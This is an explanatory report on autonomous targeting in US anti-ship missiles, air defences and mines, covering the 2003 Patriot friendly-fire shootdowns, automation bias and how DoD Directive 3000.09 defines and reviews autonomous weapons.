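# Autonomous targeting in US anti-ship missiles and submarine-hunting ships

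## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Autonomous targeting is the use of sensors and software, in place of a person, to find or choose what a weapon attacks. Two American projects drew public attention to it in the 2010s. One was an anti-ship missile that looks for its target after launch, and the other was a crewless ship meant to follow submarines for months. Rosenberg and Markoff (2016) wrote in *The Pentagon’s ‘Terminator Conundrum’*, a front-page New York Times report that October, that the Defense Department had tested "missiles that can decide what to attack" and had built ships able to hunt enemy submarines and stalk them over thousands of miles "without any help from humans".

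The article named neither weapon, but its descriptions fit the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM, or AGM-158C) and the ship Sea Hunter. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, which funds early-stage military technology for the Pentagon) developed the missile with the Navy and Lockheed Martin. Sea Hunter came out of DARPA's Anti-Submarine Warfare Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel programme (ACTUV).

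The New York Times linked the words about missiles to an article of 12 November 2014, evidently Markoff's *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (2014). Markoff described a 2013 test off Southern California in which a B-1 bomber launched an experimental missile. Pilots directed the missile for the first half of its flight, and then it broke off communication. With nobody overseeing it, he wrote, the missile "decided which of three ships to attack" and struck a 260-foot unmanned freighter.

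The 2016 article also included statements from two officials that seem to conflict with its claim that the US military had already tested a missile that decides what to attack. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, told Rosenberg and Markoff that in decisions over life and death "there will always be a man in the loop". General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the United States was about a decade away from the technology for a robot that could decide by itself whom to kill and when. Whether these statements contradict the claim depends largely on what "decide" covers, because an attack involves several decisions.

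### The steps of an attack

Suppose a warship's crew wants to hit another ship 300 kilometres away, well below the horizon, with a homing missile (one that steers itself to its target using its own sensor). The attack has eight steps, and either a person or a machine can do each one.

| Step | What it settles | If a person does it | If a machine does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Where to look | An officer sends a patrol aircraft to a stretch of sea | The missile flies a search pattern with its sensor on |
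| Detect | Whether anything is there | A radar operator notices an echo | Software flags any echo above a set strength |
| Track | Where it is going | The operator plots successive positions | Software updates course and speed |
| Classify | What it is | An analyst studies an image and calls it a destroyer | Software compares the signal with stored descriptions of ships |
| Select | Which object to attack | The captain picks one of three ships | Software ranks the three by a rule written beforehand |
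| Authorise | Whether the attack may go ahead | The captain orders the launch | Software releases the weapon once set conditions hold |
| Engage | How the weapon reaches the target | An operator steers the missile by data link | The missile homes on the ship |
| Assess | Whether it worked | An aircrew looks at the damage | A sensor reports whether the ship is still moving |

In the ordinary version of this attack, people carry out every step through the launch order, and the missile then homes in on the ship. Some steps happen twice because the ship moves after the crew finds it. The aircraft's crew searches for, detects and classifies the ship before launch, and the missile has to find it again half an hour later.

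This second pass can look like target selection even when it isn't. If the captain has picked a particular destroyer and loaded a description of it, the missile may examine three ships and discard two, but it is only classifying them, because the captain has already selected the target. If the captain has only ordered an attack on the largest warship in the area, the software selects the target, although a person still authorised the launch. In a third case, the missile might send back a picture of the ship it has ranked highest and wait for approval, so the software selects the target and a person authorises the attack. The missile and its sensor could be identical in all three cases. Markoff's sentence about the three ships off California fits the first case as well as the second.

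Official and commercial lists divide the sequence slightly differently. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, lists "engagement-related functions" that include acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators, prioritising selected targets, timing when to fire and guiding the weapon in its final approach. It also defines target selection as the determination that a target "is to be engaged", which combines selection with authorisation. The two are worth distinguishing because a person can authorise a choice that software has made.

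The US military automated these functions gradually. According to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2021), it added autonomy to munitions and fire-control systems as computers shrank, and eventually fielded weapons that operated autonomously across all of the engagement functions.

### Seeker, lock-on after launch and acquisition basket

A homing missile's seeker is the sensor and software that find the target and guide the missile to it. In some missiles, the seeker locks on to the target before launch, so the crew can check what the missile is about to hit. This isn't possible when the target is beyond the horizon. The missile instead flies towards the target's expected position, switches on its seeker and only then detects the ship, which is called lock-on after launch.

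The acquisition basket is the area that the seeker can search once it switches on. The missile could attack anything inside it, so the basket determines how much the crew has left to the machine.

The area where a target ship could be grows with the square of the time since its last sighting, because the radius of that area is the ship's speed multiplied by that time. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometres. In that time, a ship capable of 25 knots (about 46 kilometres an hour) can travel roughly 15 kilometres in any direction. If the ship was sighted at launch and the missile receives no updates, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 750 square kilometres. If the sighting was already 20 minutes old at launch, the circle would cover about 3,000 square kilometres. A new position sent to the missile five minutes before arrival would shrink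 the circle to less than 50 square kilometres.

When a crew lacks fresh information, a wide basket is therefore more likely to contain the intended ship, but also more likely to contain a tanker, a ferry or a different warship. This hardly matters in an empty ocean, but in a busy strait the software's ability to tell ships apart may be the only thing protecting the other ships.

### In, on and out of the loop

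The Defense Department sorts weapons into categories by who selects the target. The 2012 directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further ...". Some autonomous weapons are supervised, which means an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable but does not have to approve each attack. The department called these "human-supervised" in 2012 and "operator-supervised" in the reissued directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

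Most public argument uses a different vocabulary, built on the image of a decision loop with a person somewhere in relation to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), written for members of Congress, matches the two sets of terms:

| Directive 3000.09 | Loop term | Who selects the target | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Human in the loop | A person | Selects the target or target group |
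| Operator-supervised autonomous | Human on the loop | The weapon | Watches and can halt an engagement |
| Autonomous, without supervision | Human out of the loop | The weapon | Activates the weapon |

The terms in the table match only roughly. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, says that "in the loop" roughly corresponds to semi-autonomous. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* describes a version of the scheme popularised by two analysts, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, in which a person "on the loop" can stop a weapon from firing again but does not approve the shot. It says their distinctions are also matters of degree.

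Homing missiles are the hardest weapons to fit into the scheme. The department counts "fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch munitions as semi-autonomous only if their users rely on tactics, techniques and procedures that maximise the probability that the only targets in the basket when the seeker activates are ones an operator has selected. This condition concerns the crew's conduct far more than the missile's electronics, and it sets no minimum probability. A weapon can therefore count as "human in the loop" because a person selected its target earlier, even if nobody is watching it or could stop it during the last minutes of its flight.

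Officials have used the phrase in other ways too. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes an April 2026 targeting doctrine that uses "human in the loop" for systems where "a human initiates actions". A missile launched by a person meets this definition whatever it does next. The directive's own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", does not require a human in the loop either. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the standard is met when a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy a weapon that can then operate autonomously. As worded, Work's promise of a man in the loop was a stronger commitment than the written policy.

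### Steering, choosing and permission

The claim about submarine-hunting ships raises a different problem, because a vehicle can navigate with a high degree of autonomy without choosing what to attack. BAE Systems' *What is Autonomous Engagement*, a manufacturer's account, lists navigation separately from acquiring, identifying and prioritising targets. A crewless vessel that crosses an ocean, avoids other traffic and trails a submarine performs the early steps of an attack, especially tracking. If it carries no weapon, somebody else has to select the target, authorise the attack and carry it out. The 2012 directive does not apply to unarmed, unmanned platforms.

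The drone that opens Rosenberg and Markoff's article shows the same split on a small scale. In a DARPA trial on Cape Cod in 2016, a six-rotor drone flew itself around a mock village and picked out men carrying replica rifles. People had told it where to go and what to look for. It searched, detected, classified and tracked with mixed success, and on one pass it had trouble telling a minaret from an armed man. It was unarmed, but the reporters noted that the military could easily arm it.

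That remark points to another distinction, between what a machine can do and what its users permit. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by the first, as one that "can" select and engage targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon by the second, as one "intended" to engage only what an operator has selected. A missile whose software could pick a ship unaided, but whose crews always pick the ship first, could fairly be called either. A reporter looking at the software and an official looking at the procedures could therefore disagree about the missile even if both had their facts right.

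Such cases also exist among weapons other than missiles. The American company Anduril sells the Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. The company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet an operator makes the final call on each target, according to Just Security's account of a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive. Permission is also easier to change than hardware. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, reported that designers of new weapons still required human approval for lethal force, but that the weapons would need only minor modifications to act without it.

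### What to ask of each system

Labels alone will not settle whether a newspaper or an official described a weapon correctly. Four questions get closer.

Determining who picks a homing missile's target requires knowing what instructions the crew entered before launch, and whether the software was recognising a ship that somebody had chosen or selecting one itself.

The 2012 directive left "specific target group" undefined, so it was unclear how precisely a person had to choose the target. The 2023 text describes a discrete group, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, and rules out a general class or a model of tank or aircraft. Choosing a particular destroyer is therefore specific enough, but choosing destroyers in general is not. Other cases are less clear. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier.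 By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is uncertain whether the commander's original choice still covers each one. Ships can also scatter, so the same uncertainty could arise at sea.

The time between target selection and impact matters. A person can select the target two minutes or two hours before impact, but the earlier selection relies on a much older picture of the sea, and neutral ships may have sailed into the area since.

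Homing munitions generally cannot be recalled once fired, as Lipton (2023) reported in the New York Times, citing the Harpoon anti-ship missile as an example of a weapon with this kind of limited autonomy. A working data link may allow an operator to call off the attack. Without one, nobody can intervene, so the missile is not supervised in the directive's sense. It is semi-autonomous if a person selected the target before contact ended, and otherwise autonomous without supervision.

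## Weapons that selected targets before 2012

American weapons had been selecting their own targets for more than thirty years by the time of the 2013 missile test. Robert Work, who as deputy defense secretary promised in 2016 that there would always be a man in the loop, described four of them after leaving office, in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021): a mine, an anti-ship missile and two air defence systems. Each could select and attack a target that no person had designated.

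The Mk-24 "Fido", a homing torpedo that US aircraft began dropping on German submarines in May 1943, used underwater microphones to locate a submarine and steer towards it. Work classes it as semi-autonomous because a person had already chosen what it should attack. In the 1970s and 1980s the military began to field weapons that did not need a person to find the target first. For defensive weapons, the reason was a shortage of time.

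### How long a ship has

The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile from a ship's radar until the missile comes over the horizon. From a height of h metres, the distance to the horizon is √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius, and this works out at about 3.57√h kilometres. Air bends radio waves slightly downwards, so radar reaches a little further than sight. Engineers allow for the bending by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, which raises the figure to 4.12√h. The missile has a horizon of its own, and the radar can first detect it when the two horizons touch, so the distances add up:

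d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

For an antenna 20 metres above the water and a missile flying at a height of 5 metres, the radar horizon is about 28 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, just under the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. At 850 metres per second, it takes about 32 seconds.

The crew has less time than that to decide, because the defending missile also needs time to reach its target. If it averages 900 metres per second and the crew fires the instant the slower missile appears, the two meet about 21 kilometres from the ship. If the crew first spends 30 seconds identifying the object, they meet at about 14 kilometres, which still leaves time for a second shot. After the same 30 seconds, the faster missile is about 2 kilometres away and will hit in two and a half seconds. Raising the antenna to 40 metres would add only nine seconds. If six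 missiles arrive together, the crew has to divide the same 30 seconds among them.

Patriot, an Army air defence system, and Aegis, its naval counterpart, both have fully autonomous modes because many missiles may arrive at once, according to *Appropriate autonomy* in Armed Forces Journal. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can engage under human supervision when an attack comes too quickly for a person to respond. The Pentagon's 2012 directive exempted supervised defences of this kind from senior review.

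### What the crew sets and what the machine does

Phalanx, a warship's last defence, is a rapid-fire 20 mm gun with its own search and tracking radars. It entered Navy service in 1980. The crew decides beforehand whether the gun will operate manually or automatically and in which directions it may fire. In automatic operation, the software checks whether an object is closing on the ship and how fast, and opens fire if the object meets its criteria. The radar tracks both the target and the bullets, and the software corrects the aim to bring them together. An operator can order the gun to hold fire, but its effective range is only about 1.5 kilometres, which the slower missile in the example crosses in five seconds and the faster one in less than two. The most important human decision is therefore the earlier one to switch the gun to automatic.

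With Aegis, which connects the radar and missiles of a cruiser or destroyer, the crew decides more in advance. Officers enter rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, that specify what speed, height, heading and identification make an object a threat. In one setting, the system recommends an engagement and waits for approval, and in another, it launches missiles at any object that matches the rules. The crew can take back manual control or block all launches with a firing key. According to Work, both Aegis and Patriot can return quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are flying in the defended airspace.

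The Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, and its workings are better documented because of what went wrong with it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can abort the missile in flight in either mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s.

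According to Hawley, one of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was designed to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, and once a person had given permission to start, the computer controlled the battle. This was reasonable for a nuclear war, where hesitating could be disastrous. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, where a wrong classification can kill their crews.

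Hawley also found that operators had few ways to influence an engagement in automatic mode short of stopping it. He calls the software "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. His team's early studies helped the case against using the mode to engage aircraft, and the first guidance to units was not to use it at all.

This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews faced Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to take part in every step, so crews switched the system to automatic. Stories circulated of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. Hawley believes the Army left the war with far too much confidence in the system. His 1992 paper warning about this had no effect.

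### The two shootdowns of 2003

Just before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar transmissions, was heading straight for them. The system queried the aircraft's identification equipment (IFF, for "identification friend or foe") and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and launched in self-defence.

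The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave the crew no warning. It also found problems on the ground. The programmers had based Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on models from all over the world, which made the criteria broad enough to fit a Tornado descending to land. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted kind of IFF that every coalition aircraft in Iraq used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery to contact headquarters. The inquiry lists the battery's "autonomous" operation among the causes, but the word refers to this isolation, not to a firing mode.

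The summary does not give the firing mode for the Tornado engagement, but it describes people making the decision to launch. Software had detected, tracked and classified the aircraft, and the crew approved the result with little information of their own. The inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited. US Central Command, which ran the war, accepted that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

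After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left automatic mode on but kept the launchers on standby, so a battery could select a target automatically but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley explains that this safeguard failed in April, when radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who supervised several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. He had either forgotten or never known that the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first launcher to become ready fired.

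The interceptor had nothing to hit where the false track had been. It was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, and the seeker found a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The missile hit the jet and killed the pilot. In anti-ship missile terms, the jet had strayed into the acquisition basket, the area the seeker searches for a target. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

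The military's account is simpler. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Both accounts could be right about what people believed at the time, but they differ on what the error was. Central Command concluded that people misidentified a real aircraft, whereas in Hawley's account they believed a false track, and no person or battery computer ever picked out the F/A-18.

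### Why supervision failed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements certainly succeeded and the ninth probably did. The board also examined the friendly-fire incidents. It counted three, the third being an attack by an American aircraft on a Patriot battery, and identified three shortfalls.

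- The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises.
- Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft shared too little information, so a battery could be almost alone on the battlefield.
- Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and crews had learned to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, which never came.

Even a small error rate was dangerous, partly because Patriot units had so many opportunities to misidentify friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days that produced those nine missile engagements, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. About 60 Patriot units were in the field, and the board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such occasions, software that went wrong once in a million times would still have produced two potential shootdowns.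 Operators are supposed to catch these errors, but rare errors are hard to catch because nearly every earlier alert has given the operator another reason to trust the machine.

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the resulting tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Hawley prefers the term "automation misuse" and calls it a major contributor to the 2003 shootdowns. He argues that supervising an automatic weapon is a different job from operating a manual one, and in some ways harder. The operator does very little for long periods and then has to understand an unfamiliar situation within seconds. A general at the Army's air defence centre described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

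Hawley thinks people are poor at sustaining vigilance and situation awareness, the two abilities that matter in that minute. Situation awareness means knowing what is in the sky, who owns it and what it is likely to do next. An operator who has been handling each track by hand already has much of this knowledge, while one who has only watched the screen has to build it from nothing. With a minute to decide, as in the Tornado case, the easiest course is to rely on the symbol.

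The Army had made this worse after 1991 by staffing Patriot crews with less experienced people and training them less, on the common assumption that an automated system demands less skill. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles and that some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for consisting of rote drills. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

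Hawley had an interest in this conclusion because he had predicted the failure eleven years earlier. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board, which had no predictions to defend, independently found that crews had learned to trust the system. Hawley's view of individual blame is more open to dispute. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley calls this hindsight, arguing that the crews did what their training and commanders had taught them to do.

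The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, with changes to software, displays and training to support it. As an immediate remedy, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions still applied. They help prevent mistaken firings, but a ballistic missile may arrive before a battery can get permission to fire. The Army also began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote that operational tests of new Patriot software still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the test script.

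### When people made the mistake

The deadliest error involving one of these systems happened without automatic firing. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. The captain authorised the launch, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

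In the Tornado case, the Patriot software misclassified the aircraft and the crew accepted the classification. On the Vincennes, by contrast, the sensors tracked the flight path correctly, but crew members under attack misread or misreported it in a way that fitted what they expected. Work attributes the disaster to cognitive overload and suggests that better automated processing of the data might have prevented it. Because people did make the decision, the case is a problem for the view that a human decision is a safeguard in itself.

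The two cases, though, are hard to separate into human error and machine error. The Vincennes consoles displayed altitude as a number and did not show whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings during the battle. *Machine Failing* (2024), an academic study of military accidents that covers both the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, traces such accidents to software choices made long before the battle, often by contractors who had little contact with the people who would use the system. On that view, the designers had already limited what the crew could notice, and the person at the console was the last of several people to make a mistake.

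Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot are still in American service in 2026, and friendly fire remains a danger. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*, published by the defence publisher Janes, reports that the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024 and that both aviators ejected safely. Early official statements did not disclose whether the ship had fired automatically or on a person's order, so the incident cannot yet be attributed to either.

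### Weapons sent out to search

Defensive systems stay with their crews, who can at least try to intervene. The US military has been much more hesitant about offensive weapons that search for targets far away, where crews cannot intervene.

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. A crew fired it along the bearing of an enemy ship, using an estimate of the range. The missile began weaving from side to side to search for the ship before it reached the expected position. According to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a technical reference page, the missile searched passively for radar transmissions from enemy ships and locked on with its own active radar, which was much like that of the shorter-range Harpoon missile.

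The programmed search covered the area the target could have reached at full speed since launch. CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives the missile's range as 460 kilometres, which is a half-hour flight at about three quarters of the speed of sound. In that time, a 30-knot warship could have reached any point in an area of about 2,400 square kilometres. A radar echo shows a ship's presence but not its nationality.

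Some work classifies TASM as an autonomous weapon because it searched an area for a target whose position was uncertain. That label is debatable, since the crew normally had a particular enemy ship in mind. As with other missiles that lock on after launch, whether the label fits depends on how likely TASM was to find that ship before any other.

The Navy never used TASM in combat and did not keep it long. The Naval Institute explains that the fleet could not yet identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and that a fast ship could move a long way before a subsonic missile arrived. According to CSIS, the Navy removed all TASMs from its warships in 1994 and later converted them to other Tomahawk versions. It has since returned to long-range anti-ship missiles with the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, a new ship-attacking version, and with the longer-ranged successor to Harpoon that became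 LRASM.

CAPTOR (from "encapsulated torpedo"), a deep-water mine that the Navy fielded in 1979, went further than TASM in that no one chose a particular submarine for it to attack. A crew anchored the mine to the seabed and activated it, and its sonar then listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. If it detected the sound signature of a hostile submarine, it released a torpedo that homed on the submarine. People decided where to lay the mine and when to activate it, but they did not supervise it after that.

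Work considers the risk of a mistaken attack to have been extremely low, because no civilians travel underwater in those areas and allied submarine crews would have known where the mines were and kept away. His argument leaves out neutral submarines, whose captains would not have had that information. It also shows that CAPTOR was safe mainly because of where it was laid, since a mine that selected targets the same way in a shipping lane would have been far more dangerous. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines, so it does not cover weapons like this (2023 text, annotated by CNAS, 2023). The Navy has retired CAPTOR and in the early 2020s was developing a replacement called Hammerhead, another moored mine that releases a torpedo.

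The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was developed for use against land targets, in response to the mobile launchers that fired Scuds in 1991 and then drove off to hide. It was a small loitering munition, a weapon that flies around an area until it finds something to attack. According to Work, it could fly 70 miles (about 110 kilometres), search an area of 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and destroy any object whose signature matched its library of approved targets. It could search a larger area if the area was closer, because it would have more fuel left. An operator would set the search area and the types of target, and the weapon would then select which vehicle to attack.

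LOCAAS passed its tests, but the military never fielded it. Work says Pentagon leaders feared it would attack the wrong target, and that this danger grew with the size of the area and the length of the search. A data link would have let an operator check the target first, but it would have made the weapon more expensive and added a connection that an enemy could disrupt. Work supports this account by citing the 2012 directive's requirement that weapons finish an engagement within the time their commanders intend, or else stop or ask for further instructions. The directive expresses the same concern, but it came years after the LOCAAS programme and so cannot have been the reason for the decision.

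The objection to LOCAAS is clearer when the weapon is compared with the CBU-105, a bomb that the Air Force did use. Deployed in 1999, the CBU-105 releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each munition uses laser and infrared sensors to select a vehicle and attack it. American aircraft dropped it in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. As with LOCAAS, a machine chose between vehicles, but Work counts the bomb as semi-autonomous because a person had selected the group. When released at a higher altitude, the munitions can cover about 15 acres. The LOCAAS search box was more than 2,600 times as large, and the weapon could spend much longer in it, so its operator would have known less about what was there.

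The Pentagon decided these cases one at a time and had no general rule on how much a weapon could do by itself. By 2009, according to Work, weapon designers were asking the Office of the Secretary of Defense what the limit was.

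## The 2012 directive on autonomy and how officials explained it

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, on 21 November 2012. A departmental working group had already reviewed how the military used autonomy, what it had learned from older weapons and how it might use autonomy in future. That summer the Defense Science Board had urged the department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", according to the Federation of American Scientists. Two days before the signing, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

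Carter's directive set design and testing rules for the weapons it covered and required approval from senior officials for some of them, but it did not impose a ban. Because it is a policy and not a law, the Pentagon's leaders can change it on their own authority.

### What the directive covers and leaves out

The directive's stated aim is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The Department of Defense defined these as uses of force that damage people or objects the operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The possible causes it listed include coding errors, jamming, human error and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, so both Patriot shootdowns of 2003 would qualify. An attack on the right target can also qualify. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging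 Technologies* (2018), a US paper for the United Nations weapons talks, gives the example of a weapon that strikes an authorised target after the two sides have negotiated a ceasefire.

The directive applies to the whole Defense Department, but not to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones. It covers every stage from design to use and expressly includes "guided munitions that can independently select and discriminate targets". It excludes cyber operations, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, and unexploded ordnance. It also excludes mines and unarmed, unmanned platforms, and these two exclusions are more relevant to this report.

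A crewless ship that follows a submarine and reports its position can help another force attack the submarine. Yet none of the directive's testing, training or review duties apply to the ship while it is unarmed. If the Navy added a weapon, the directive would cover the ship, but by then its design might be years old. Human Rights Watch recalled in 2023 that critics had raised a similar problem with early armed drones, which they said had escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance.

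Because the directive excludes mines, its rules do not cover CAPTOR, a mine that released a homing torpedo, even though CAPTOR fits the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive would apply to a crewless boat that carried the same torpedo and followed the same rule for releasing it. It gives no reason for the difference.

### Design and testing

The directive requires every weapon it covers to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It never defines this standard, but it adds more concrete requirements. The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If it can't finish an engagement within the time its commander and operator intend, it must stop or request further instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and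 switch its functions on and off.

After a weapon's first operational tests, its developers must test any further software change, partly by repeating old tests to check that the update has not broken a safety feature. They must also look for new "operating states" and for changes in how the weapon moves from one state to another. Suppose a missile can cruise, search or home on a target, and an update lets it return from homing to searching if it loses the ship. The update adds no new state, but the missile might now find a second ship and attack that one instead. Such a change can require new operational tests of the whole weapon.

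In its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), Human Rights Watch doubted that testing a weapon beforehand could show that it would protect civilians in every circumstance, because enemies change their behaviour in response to it. That is true of any weapon. For weapons that need senior review, the directive requires less than this. They must be tested to a standard that matches the possible consequences of a failure.

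The directive also sets a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as armed drones. If the platform loses contact with its operator, the weapon must not select and attack new targets by itself. The rule does not mention missiles launched from crewed aircraft or ships, though those missiles may lose contact just as easily.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive lets three uses of autonomy go through the department's ordinary approval process. Anything else within its scope needs senior review.

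| Weapon and intended use | Approval under the 2012 directive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon, lethal or not | Ordinary process | A homing missile fired at a ship that an operator has selected |
| Supervised autonomous weapon defending a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks, and not selecting people as targets | Ordinary process | Phalanx or Aegis in automatic operation |
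| Autonomous weapon using non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Ordinary process | A jammer that chooses which radars to jam |
| Any other use of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon | Senior review, twice | A loitering munition that searches for vehicles to destroy |
| Mines, unarmed vehicles and cyber operations | Outside the directive | CAPTOR |

LOCAAS, the loitering munition that the military never fielded, would have needed senior review because it was an offensive weapon that chose which vehicles to attack. The older Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile is harder to classify. It would have been exempt if its crews could make it likely that the missile would find only the ship they had chosen.

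The exemption for defensive weapons leaves unclear whether firing at a crewed vehicle counts as targeting humans. A supervised weapon may not select "humans as targets", but a Patriot battery in automatic mode can fire at an aircraft with a pilot inside. Officials evidently treat the aircraft as the target and not the pilot, since they describe Patriot and Aegis as the kind of defence the rule allows. The restriction therefore protects people inside vehicles much less than it protects people in the open.

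Three officials conduct the senior review: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All three must approve the weapon before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. At the first review, they check that the design allows for human judgment and guards against failure and tampering, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have made a preliminary assessment. At the second, they require test results, adequate training and instructions for operators, and a completed legal review.

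The service developing a weapon is responsible for submitting it for review, so it is also the first to judge whether the weapon needs one. The directive explained little about what happened next. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security later told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that it had not been clear how to start a review or whom to approach.

The three officials can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review's requirements "in cases of urgent military operational need". A waiver can remove every requirement except the legal review, and the directive does not define what counts as urgent. Human Rights Watch called this a "loophole within this loophole", because it regarded the senior review itself as a way around a ban.

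### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

That description depends on a common misreading. The phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the directive, and senior review is the normal route to approval, not an exception to a ban, for any weapon outside the three exempt uses, including one that would select and kill targets without supervision. Human Rights Watch (2013) nevertheless announced in a press release that the directive "for now" required a human to be "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force. Its longer review described the policy as in effect a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, with the possibility of waivers.

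Mark Gubrud (2012) made the opposite mistake in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Writing for a group that opposes autonomous weapons, he thought the directive presumed that the United States would go on to build and use them. He quoted an instruction that commanders "shall" use autonomous weapons in accordance with the directive's rules, but that instruction governs how commanders use weapons they have been given and does not require them to acquire any.

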